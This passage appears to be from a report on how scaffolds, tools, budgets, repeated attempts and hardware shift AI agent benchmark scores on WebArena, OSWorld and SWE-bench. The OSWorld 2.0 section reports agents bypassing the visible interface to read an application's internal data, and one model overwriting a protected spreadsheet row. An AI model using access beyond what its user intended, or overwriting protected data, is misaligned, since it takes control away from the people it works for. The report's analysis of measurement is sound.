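| Simplified page text | 37.1% | 2,891 | 12.0 |
| Selected parts of earlier pages | 38.2% | 3,051 | 8.6 |
| Planning commands | 43.1% | 2,931 | 9.0 |

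The first change removed commands that the model misused, such as hovering, key combinations and jumping to a web address. It also added commands for taking notes and for stopping with an answer. Runs became twice as long, so part of the gain may come from the agent giving up early less often.

The second change gave the model the whole page and removed scrolling, because agents tended to scroll up and down when they were stuck. GPT-5.5 also tended to do this in the 2026 audit of WebArena-Lite.

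The third change merged duplicate labels and converted tables to a plainer text format. It raised the overall score, but the score on GitLab tasks, where the agent sometimes overlooked simpler solutions, fell from 35.0% to 26.7%. The last two changes affect memory and planning more than the page view, so about 21 of the 27 points came from changes to the page view and the commands.

The final agent read about a third more text per step than the original, so shorter input can't explain its advantage. The size of each gain depends on the order of the changes. The researchers also improved the code that carries out clicks and typing, which may account for some of the rise. On a subset of 190 tasks, the full set of changes also helped Gemini 1.5 Flash, which rose from 11.6% to 33.7%, while GPT-4 Turbo rose from 14.2% to 44.2%.

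These changes made the test easier because the agent no longer had to scroll or hover, and it could choose from a drop-down menu with one command instead of two. Its 43.1% score therefore reflects finding information and deciding what to do more than skill at operating a browser. The format might also work less well on other sites because, as Yang, Liu and colleagues point out, many real shops load more products only when the user scrolls down.

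### Programming interfaces instead of a browser

An API lets a program request data from a service without opening its web pages. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o access to the APIs of WebArena's sites. In one task, the agent had to count the commits (saved changes) that the user SaptakS made to a code project. The browsing agent logged in, opened the list of commits and scrolled, but used up its 15 steps before finding any by that user. The API agent requested the list and counted the matching names with three lines of Python.

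The researchers compared an agent that could only browse, one that could only write code and call APIs, and one that could do both:

| Site | API endpoints (kinds of request) | Browser only | APIs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Store admin | 556 (same set) | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
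| Forum | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Several sites | – | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | – | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

On GitLab and the map, which have good APIs, adding a browser made almost no difference. It helped much more on the store's admin pages, where some tasks have no suitable API. One such task is to delete the negative reviews of a product. The combined agent found the product's address through the API, then opened the page and deleted the reviews in the browser.

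Having both the API and the browser sometimes hurt performance. When asked for the email address of a project's most active contributor, the API agent found it with a single request. The combined agent browsed instead and ran out of steps.

The 24-point gain from adding APIs to browsing probably overstates what APIs contribute. On the forum, the combined agent passed 51.9% of the tasks, while the other two agents' scores add up to only 29.3%. Some of the extra passes could come from mixing the tools within a task, but the combined agent also ran in a different scaffold from the browsing agent. AgentOccam reached 61.3% on the forum and 43.1% overall without APIs, so a better browsing agent was clearly possible. It used a different model and some corrected graders, so the comparison is rough. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) cites the 24-point gain as evidence that direct access is better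 than browser automation, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

API access also depends on work done for each site. The forum had only 18 endpoints and no documentation, so Song and colleagues added 13 endpoints and had GPT-4o write the documentation. The API agent's score on the forum rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. Half of 100 tasks sampled from all the sites were impossible with APIs alone, and the agent passed 33 of the other 50.

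Someone who only wants a commit count won't care how the agent got it. But a high score earned with APIs is weak evidence of how well the agent would do on a site without them.

### Terminal or screen on a desktop

A desktop offers the same choice, because it has a terminal as well as windows and menus. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's 361 tasks (roughly 54) need only a terminal. In a further 30% (roughly 108), the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts.

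Some of these tasks are meant for the terminal, such as force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. In others the user doesn't specify a method. For example, an agent can install an extension in the code editor VS Code through its menus or with one command.

In one of Epoch AI's examples, the user wants every blank cell in B1:E30 filled with the value of the cell above. The spreadsheet is already open in LibreOffice.

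An agent using the mouse and keyboard finds an empty spreadsheet cell in the screenshot, selects it together with the filled cell above, and presses Ctrl+D to copy the value down. It repeats this for every empty cell, scrolling if some rows are off the screen, and then saves the file. Twenty empty cells would take about 60 clicks and key presses, and a click on the wrong row could put a wrong value in the sheet.

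With a script, the agent needs the screen only to find out which file the user means. If the file is called `sheet.xlsx`, this would do the rest:

```
from openpyxl import load_workbook
book = load_workbook("sheet.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for row in range(2, 31):
    for col in range(2, 6):
        if sheet.cell(row, col).value is None:
            sheet.cell(row, col).value = sheet.cell(row - 1, col).value
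book.save("sheet.xlsx")
```

The script checks columns B to E from row 2 down to row 30 and copies the value above into each blank cell. Because it works downwards, consecutive blanks in a column all get the right value. The effort is the same however many gaps there are. LibreOffice may still have the old version open, and saving from there could overwrite the script's work.

An OSWorld agent can produce the same spreadsheet with Python or with the mouse, and the grader checks only the result. A model's score can therefore rise because the model got better at Python, even if it is no better at using a mouse.

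### How the OSWorld leaderboard separates runs

The official OSWorld-Verified results record some of these differences. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of those results from August 2026, shows each entry's step limit and whether the agent used an accessibility tree, coding actions or multiple attempts. A separate table covers models that used none of these three aids.

Agents have almost stopped using accessibility trees. Among the results above 35%, only the August 2025 runs of one small model, AutoGLM-OS-9B, used them. The model's September version scored 48.0% without the tree, compared with 47.3% in August with it.

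Coding actions are common near the top. The highest score, 90.2%, belongs to Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which used them. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without any of the three aids, and on 361 tasks a gap of four points could be chance. The entries for Claude Opus 4.5, all with a limit of 100 steps, show why the coding label alone explains little:

| Scaffold | Coding actions | Multiple attempts | Pass rate |
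|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath Screen Agent | No | No | 67.1% |
| Agent S3 | Yes | No | 66.0% |
| Agent S3 | Yes | Yes, ten | 72.6% |
| HIPPO Agent | Yes | No | 74.5% |
| VLAA-GUI | Yes | No | 76.3% |

The best of these scaffolds used code, but Agent S3 with code scored no higher on a single attempt than UiPath's agent without it. The scaffolds differ in many other ways, so the table can't show how much coding actions affect scores.

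An agent with "no coding actions" may still write code, because it can open a terminal and type commands if it controls the keyboard. Epoch AI saw agents install Python packages even though their scaffolds had no tool for running code.

Another version of the benchmark, OSWorld-MCP, adds ready-made tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. The *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 35.3% with a 15-step limit. Yutori lists 31.2% for the same model and limit without these tools. The scores come from separate tests, so they are weak evidence that the tools helped.

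### Code in a test of screen use

OSWorld 2.0 is meant to test the use of graphical programs, and it gives every model screenshots as its observation. Even so, *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort more evenly, with about 37% on such work and 37% on the graphical interface. These figures come from one run per task, so they don't show which approach works better.

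The two approaches can fail differently on the same task. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure but missed one approval.

In about a third of the 216 runs by the two models, the agent bypassed the visible interface. For example, it might use the browser's programming functions to read an application's internal data instead of opening the relevant page. This can be efficient, but a user may not have wanted the agent to have that access.

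Screenshots also create a difficulty that people don't have. In one task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen on a travel site. The model finds the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the model clicks, so it can miss even when it has understood the page.

### One tool call per step or several

The scaffold also determines how much the agent may do before it sees the result. Filling in a form might take six steps if the model can make only one tool call per step. If it can send a batch of calls, it can click the first field, type a name, move to the next field and so on in a single step. But if a pop-up appears after the first click, the remaining calls may go to the wrong place.

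*OSWORLD 2.0* compares the two settings for two models at maximum reasoning effort, with a limit of 500 steps:

| Model and setting | Completion | Partial score | Tool calls per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, single calls | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched calls | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single calls | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 |
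| Claude Opus 4.8, batched calls | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | 103 |

With batching, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each made at least about twice as many tool calls in roughly half as many steps. The cost per task fell slightly, from about $36 to $34 for Opus 4.7 and from $76 to $72 for Opus 4.8.

Completion rose by about five tasks for Opus 4.7 and two for Opus 4.8. With only 108 tasks, either gain could be chance, and Opus 4.7's partial score didn't rise. The change in the number of calls is much clearer. It means a 500-step limit allows far more activity with batching, so two runs with the same limit may not have had the same budget.

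The setting also affects comparisons between companies' models. GPT-5.5 always batches its calls and completed 13.0% of the tasks. Opus 4.7 was about one percentage point ahead of it with single calls and five points ahead with batched calls. Epoch AI records each run's tool setting in its OSWorld 2.0 data, so readers can check which one was used.

### A zoom tool and a longer reply

Small repairs to a tool can also affect scores. According to gentic.news, a site that tracks agents, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.8% on OSWorld-Verified after two changes to its scaffold. One fixed its zoom tool, which shows the model an enlarged part of the screen, and the other raised the limit on each reply from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model's reasoning can use up much of a reply, so a low limit may cut the reply off before the model gives an action.

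LLM Stats, which compares models, attributes part of Claude Opus 4.8's gain on the benchmark to the same two changes. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, less than one point above the revised score for Opus 4.7, a difference of two or three tasks out of 361. A reader who compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7's unrevised score would have credited the model with an improvement that came partly from the scaffold.

The same update might explain why gentic.news lists Claude Mythos Preview at 79.6% and R&D World lists it at 85.4%, but this is a guess.

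### Internet access

Internet access is another test condition that can raise a score, either by helping the agent do the task or by letting it find the answer. Some OSWorld tasks need live websites, and an agent may also have to look up documentation or download a package such as `openpyxl` for the spreadsheet script. But the answers to OSWorld's tasks and SWE-bench's public tasks are also online.

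OSWorld 2.0 lets agents search the open web, so its developers renamed most of their copied websites, calling the copy of Gmail MailHub, for example. Otherwise an agent that closed a tab might go to the real Gmail by mistake.

Cutting off internet access makes it harder for agents to find answers online, but it also changes the tasks. If `openpyxl` isn't already installed, an offline agent can't download it and may have to fill in spreadsheet cells by hand. Testers can avoid this by installing common packages in advance. They have to leave out tasks that need live websites, as OpenAI did when it ran GPT-6 Astra only on OSWorld 2.0's offline tasks.

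In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both cut live internet access in internal testing. The same model's scores may therefore differ before and after the change, particularly on tasks where agents previously searched the web or installed software.

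## How steps, tokens, time and repeated attempts change the score

Even with the right tools, an agent fails a task if its run ends before it finishes the work. Testers can limit a run in several ways:

| Limit | What it restricts | How an agent can fail a task it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Rounds of observing and acting | The run ends with a form filled in but not submitted |
| Tokens per reply | The length of one reply, often including the reasoning | The reply ends before it gets to the action |
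| Tokens or money per run | Everything the model reads and writes | Long test logs use up the budget before the repair is finished |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model writes before it acts | The model acts on a first guess and overlooks a condition |
| Time | Minutes or hours from start to finish | A slow server uses up the time |
| Hardware | Memory and processors in the environment | The machine runs out of memory and kills the agent's program |
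| Attempts | Tries at each task | The only try happens to go wrong |

The choice between a step limit and a token limit can favour one model over another. With one tool call per step on OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 used 191 steps and about 260,000 output tokens per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 used 318 steps and about 150,000 output tokens. A tight step limit would therefore hurt Opus 4.7 more, and a tight token limit would do the opposite.

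### Step limits

When XLANG Lab reran agents on OSWorld-Verified in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0% (about 33 to 83 of the 361 tasks), depending on its step budget.

Extra steps help only if the agent is making progress. On the *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard*, increasing the limit from 15 to 50 steps raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 35.3% to 43.3% and o3's from 20.4% to 25.2%. The score of Qwen2.5-VL, a weaker open model, fell from 15.8% to 14.8%.

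On the much longer workflows of OSWorld 2.0, the step limit can decide which model looks better. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists the official partial scores at three limits:

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, batched calls | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single calls | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single calls | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |
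| MiniMax M3, single calls | 8.2% | 16.6% | 22.3% |

With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 scores more than twice as high as Opus 4.7, but at 500 steps they are level. GPT-5.5 took only 95 steps on average with the 500-step limit, so the higher limits rarely affected it.

The gap at 150 steps is partly because only GPT-5.5 batched its calls here. Opus 4.7 averaged about 161 steps per task when it batched calls under a 500-step limit, so with batching it would probably have lost much less at the lowest limit.

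### What more tokens bought on OSWorld 2.0

GPT-5.5's completion rate also barely moved. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, it stayed near 14% at all three step limits, on about 37,000 output tokens per task. (The main results give 13.0%, which is one task fewer.) The Claude models completed more tasks but wrote far more:

| Model, batched calls, 500 steps | Completion | Partial score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
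|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,000 | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | $33.60 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | $72.40 | $351 |

The last column divides the cost per task by the completion rate. GPT-5.5 wrote a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.7 but cost three quarters as much per task. Opus 4.7 completed more tasks, which made it slightly cheaper per completed task.

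GPT-5.5 used fewer than 3,000 output tokens for each of the first 14 points of completion. *OSWORLD 2.0* calculates that each point beyond that took roughly 25,000 to 30,000. These figures compare three different models, so they don't show how much any one of them would gain by generating more tokens.

When GPT-5.5's budget increased from 150 to 300 steps, its partial score rose by almost three points, but its completion rate stayed about the same. This is unsurprising, because an agent can meet more of a task's checkpoints without completing it.

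Extra steps are least likely to help agents pass the last few checkpoints. An agent that has forgotten a condition or missed a message usually doesn't detect the error, so it finishes early with budget unused. In the expense-claim task, one agent read the rules on account codes, checked the bank charges and submitted the claim, but a claim submitted this way can still contain wrong fields or lack documents. Recovering from errors and repairing them made up less than 7% of the agents' activity across the models studied. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports that the best agents completed almost nothing on the longest workflows, regardless of the step budget.

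The gap between models, however, is larger in completion than in partial score. Opus 4.8 wrote six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored 7.6 points higher in completion and 5.3 points higher in partial score. Opus 4.8 may simply be better at finishing a job, in which case giving GPT-5.5 the same number of tokens wouldn't close the gap.

### Pass@k

An agent can fail a task once and pass it on the next try. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. To estimate it, testers run *n* attempts at a task, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number that pass, *c*:

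pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one pass.

Suppose an agent passes a task in 3 of 10 attempts. The formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 for the same ten runs is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%.

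Treating the measured 30% as the agent's true pass rate and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵, which is 83.2%, gives too low an answer on average. The measured rate will be somewhat too high or too low by chance, and an underestimate lowers the result more than an equal overestimate raises it.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks, and it depends on how an agent's passes are spread across them. An agent that always passes the same 30% of tasks and always fails the others has a pass@1 and a pass@5 of 30%. If it instead has a 30% chance of passing every task on each attempt, its pass@1 is still 30%, but its pass@5 is about 83%. A large gap between the two scores is therefore a sign that the agent's results vary between attempts at the same task.

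Averaging several runs estimates the result of one attempt more precisely without raising the score. Anthropic, for example, ran Claude Fable 5.1 five times on OSWorld 2.0 and reported the mean. Reporting only the best of several full runs raises the score. If a model's total score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of three runs will be about 1.7 points above its average.

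Pass@k can also reward guessing. In OSWorld's ambiguous task about aligning a text box, for example, an agent might interpret the instruction differently on each of two attempts. Pass@k counts the task as done if either interpretation matches the grader's, even though the agent never worked out what the user meant.

### When the agent has to choose

With pass@k, the grader uses the answer to pick out the successful attempt. A system without the grader has to choose among its own attempts and may choose a wrong one. Agentless, for example, failed 30 tasks for which it had written a correct patch.

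Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, built a system that chooses among repeated attempts at an OSWorld task. It runs the Agent S3 scaffold ten times on the task, with up to 100 steps each time. A model then compares the screenshots from before and after each action and writes down what changed. For clicks, it also gets an enlarged view of the spot, to check whether clicking "Save", for example, did anything. Another model compares the ten accounts, along with the first and last screenshots, and picks one run to submit.

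| Model | Method | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One attempt | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | Ten attempts, compared side by side | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | One attempt | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Ten attempts, each scored separately | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Ten attempts, compared side by side | 60.2% |

Ten attempts raised the score by 7.3 points for GPT-5 and 10.4 for GPT-5 Mini. For GPT-5 Mini, the gain depended heavily on how the system chose among the attempts. When a judge scored each run separately from 1 to 5 and the system took the highest-scoring run, breaking ties at random, almost all of the gain disappeared.

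Even with the better judge, ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini scored slightly below one attempt by GPT-5. Agent S3's 72.6% on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard also came from this method, using five attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 and five by GPT-5, so it isn't a score for Opus 4.5 alone.

Choosing a good run gets harder as the number of candidates grows. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested model judges on the work of research agents. The judges were less accurate at identifying the one good run when it was among several flawed runs than when it was paired with one. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a random guess is right half the time with two candidates and a fifth of the time with five. The drop was largest when judges had to compare how the agents had worked, which meant following several long records at once.

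An agent can also choose among alternatives at every step instead of at the end. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which the model proposes several actions, a selector picks one, and the scaffold runs only that one. A step limit doesn't count the extra proposals, so an agent that generates ten actions and runs one uses up only one step. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues object that this approach can commit an agent to a difficult route, since all the proposals continue from the same point. Separate runs can take different routes from the start.

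### Memory and machine speed

Hardware can move a score by several points, though it seems less likely to matter than steps or attempts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anthropic began the experiment after its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability, caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail.

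Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The official leaderboard's system let containers exceed it temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The score was six points higher with no limit than under the strict limit.

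The drop in infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5% does not fully explain this. When containers could use up to three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the change in the score was small enough to be chance, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Most of the gain came above three times the recommendation. Between that level and no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four points. Agents could now use methods that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

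In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under the strict limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. Changing from a generous limit to a strict one therefore shifts the advantage from models that make good use of large tools to models that happen to use few resources.

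The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each and found that a fivefold increase in memory raised the score by 1.54 points. That gain is larger than the gap between some neighbouring models at the top of the Verified leaderboard.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed to a container and a higher limit at which the system kills it. It advises setting the two so that scores at each level differ only by chance. Until testers publish and match their settings, it suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under three points.

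Under a time limit, the score also depends on how fast the model's servers respond. If a task needs 50 steps and the limit is an hour, an agent that takes 50 seconds per step finishes in about 42 minutes. At 80 seconds per step, it needs about 67 minutes and fails, even if it would have taken the same actions. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its service was slower when busy, but it didn't measure this effect.

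### Scores as a curve

Because all these limits affect the result, a curve of scores against cost is more informative than one number. CursorBench, a coding benchmark run by the company Cursor, provides points on such a curve because it tests models at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, that model scored 73.4% at maximum effort and 68.0% at medium effort, where it cost $3.53 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% at maximum effort and cost $5.69 per task. Fable 5.1 therefore led by about six points at maximum effort, and at medium effort it scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's maximum for less than two thirds of the price.

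Testers can also get a curve from a single set of long runs by saving the agent's work at intervals and grading each version. Anthropic did this on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. It compared one agent with a team of five and with a lead agent that could start helpers as needed. The team took half as long as the single agent to pass an average of 60% of the hidden tests. The lead agent with helpers took longer than the team to reach that score but had the highest score at the end. Both groups used more tokens than the single agent to reach a given score, so the best of the three depends on whether time, money or the final result matters most.

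Anthropic calculated run times from token counts, assuming fixed speeds, and added the measured time the tools took, so that busy servers wouldn't distort the times. The curve still doesn't show exactly what would happen under a real time limit, because an agent that knew it had ten minutes might write a simple working version first, while one with no limit might spend that time planning.

Comparing agents at equal budgets also depends on whether the budget is measured in steps, tokens or dollars. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 uses far fewer output tokens than Opus 4.8 and costs about a third as much, but takes almost as many steps. A token limit restricts some scaffolds more than others, because their token use can differ 40-fold. Epoch AI's data includes the step budget, reasoning setting and estimated cost of each OSWorld 2.0 run, so readers can choose the comparison they need.

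A better scaffold can raise an agent's score while using fewer model calls, so a low score doesn't always mean the agent needed a bigger budget. On OSWorld, Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% with about 35 model calls per task, while its predecessor, Agent S2, scored 48.8% with about 74.

### When a cap hides what a model can do

Cost limits make comparisons fairer for someone choosing a product, but they can hide a capability. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.7 got a partial score of 20.3% with 150 steps and 49.1% with 500, so a tester who could afford only 150 might have concluded that it was poor at long office tasks. This matters most when testing whether a model can do something at all, such as in a test for dangerous abilities, because someone with more money could raise the limit. Prices also fall, so a budget that seems extravagant now may be ordinary a year later.

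For this reason, Anthropic ran ProgramBench without its usual six-hour limit to measure coding over long histories. The same concern applies to the early SWE-bench Pro results, because GPT-5 later scored much higher with more turns and no cost limit, although the tests had also changed.

A curve of score against step limit shows whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. MiniMax M3 gained almost six points between 300 and 500 steps, so its 22.3% is probably below what it could reach with more steps. GPT-5.5's curve is flat, which shows only that a higher step limit doesn't help it. Most of its runs ended well before the limit, and its score might still rise if it were told to check its work before finishing or given several attempts with a good judge.

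## How far scores move when only the scaffold changes

A model will usually score differently in two equally good scaffolds, because chance affects every run. Chance can explain a gap of a few points on most of these benchmarks, but not the largest reported gaps, which exceed 20 points.

### How large a gap chance can produce

A score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. For a score of 20% on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the standard error is 3.8 points. The difference between two scores includes both errors, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. By this calculation, two agents' scores would have to differ by about 5 points on Verified, or 11 on OSWorld 2.0, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

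This is too cautious when both agents attempt the same tasks, because neither can be lucky enough to get an easier set. Tasks that both pass or both fail also say nothing about which agent is better, so only the disagreements matter. If, out of *n* tasks, agent A alone passes *b* and agent B alone passes *c*, then:

difference = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the model Kimi K3 on all 642 tasks of a repaired SWE-bench Pro, run in two open-source scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode. The results agreed on 619 tasks. OpenCode alone passed 17 and Pi alone passed 6, so OpenCode scored 11 tasks, or 1.7 points, higher. The standard error of this difference is √23/642, or about 0.75 points, which gives a 95% margin of ±1.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Treating the two pass rates as if they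 came from separate sets of tasks would widen the margin to ±1.9 points, too wide to detect the difference.

Even this result is weak evidence, because it was the only significant one among six comparisons on two models. With no real differences, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

Pairing also helps on Verified. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 254 submissions to the public SWE-bench leaderboards. Neighbouring entries in the top thirty on Verified typically disagreed on 61 tasks. At that level of disagreement, a paired comparison can detect a gap of about three points, compared with five for an unpaired one. The typical gap between neighbours was only one task, too small for either to detect.

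Many studies report the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. This gap tends to grow with the number of scaffolds tested. If equally good scaffolds each had an independent error of 1.8 points, the highest score would exceed the lowest by an average of about three points with three scaffolds and more than five with nine.

### Large gaps

Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, apparently in percentage points. It considers the scaffold the set-up choice that most affects an agent's benchmark score.

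The public leaderboard shows even wider ranges. Liu and colleagues found nine scaffolds that had run Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Verified, with scores from 33.6% to 63.4%. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points. But different teams made these submissions at different times, so prompts, budgets and effort varied as well. The software under a single scaffold name can also change. EPAM, a software company, submitted results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times under one scaffold name, and they rose from 39.6% to 55.4% and then 62.8%.

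The gaps on WebArena can be even wider. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published GPT-4o scores, again from separate reports, that range from 19.2% to 54.6% depending on the scaffold.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared two scaffolds on 50 tasks selected from SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent has special commands for searching and editing code, while the other was a generalist scaffold also used for scientific and customer service tasks. With o4-mini at low reasoning effort, SWE-agent passed 27 tasks (54%) and the generalist passed 3 (6%), a gap far too large to be due to chance even on such a small set. The researchers warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is, so a fault in the generalist might explain part of the gap.

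*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general-purpose scaffolds under closer control. It used the same prompt and time limit for every scaffold, blocked internet access, and ran each combination three times on 350 bug-fixing tasks in eight groups of programming languages.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
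| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7% | 45.1% | 74.9% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |
| Gap between best and worst | 10.2 | 24.3 | 10.2 |

The two lowest rows are related because Meta-Harness, which uses a model to rewrite a scaffold automatically, started from GenericAgent here. It also used feedback from the same 350 tasks, which probably inflated its scores. Without these two rows, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. GenericAgent was also much cheaper to run, at $12 for the whole benchmark with the DeepSeek model, compared with $36 for Hermes Agent and $99 for ZeroClaw.

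The largest difference in the study came from a change in how one scaffold submitted patches. In a bare version of the set-up, GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw had to write out its patch as text. SWE-bench's grader couldn't apply 69.1% of these patches, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break, and the pass rate was 19.3%. In the full version, the model edited the files, the test software generated the patch from those edits, and the pass rate rose to 71.2%.

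### Small gaps

Vats and Golev found much smaller differences when they ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Each model's pass rates were within eight points of one another. However, they used only 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a command-line benchmark. The 95% interval for the eight-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the study can't rule out a large effect.

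Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. They acknowledge that the scaffolds count tokens differently, and the ratio probably overstates the real difference. Goose's reported total for Qwen works out to only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for a scaffold that resends a growing history, while OpenCode's works out to about 26,000.

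OpenCode and OpenHands report tokens the same way, so comparing their token counts is safer. Their pass rates were identical with each model, but OpenCode used 36% more tokens per solved task with Qwen and 83% more with MiniMax.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified in two very different scaffolds. Guo and colleagues list 76.8% for the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% for the much larger OpenHands, a difference of four tasks out of 500. This wasn't a controlled test, and the mini-SWE-agent run used extended reasoning. At medium reasoning effort, Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in mini-SWE-agent, so the reasoning setting changed the score three times as much as the scaffold did.

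The comparison by Dan and colleagues is better controlled because they ran three models in three scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode) with the same 50-minute limit. Unlike mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode have dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing. They also let a command run until it finishes, while mini-SWE-agent stops it after 30 seconds.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap |
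|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

The scaffold affected Kimi K3's token use more than its accuracy. The model used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million per solved task in all three scaffolds.

### Why some gaps are large and others small

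The small gaps are mostly between scaffolds that already do the basics well. Pi, OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent all let a model find code, edit it, run tests and submit the result. Once a scaffold does this reliably, extra features add little on short repair tasks.

Some of the largest gaps appear when a scaffold lacks one of these basics or doesn't suit the task. In the bare OpenClaw set-up, GLM 5.1 could often repair the code but couldn't submit the repair in a form the grader accepted. The generalist scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues tested lacked SWE-agent's interface for working on repositories. The labels "general" and "task-specific" don't fully capture this difference, because OpenClaw is a general-purpose scaffold and did well once the test software took over writing the patch.

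*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) separates the two kinds of failure by counting runs that end normally with a result the grader can read, correct or not. If a low-scoring scaffold also has a low count, it is probably causing failures on tasks the model could do.

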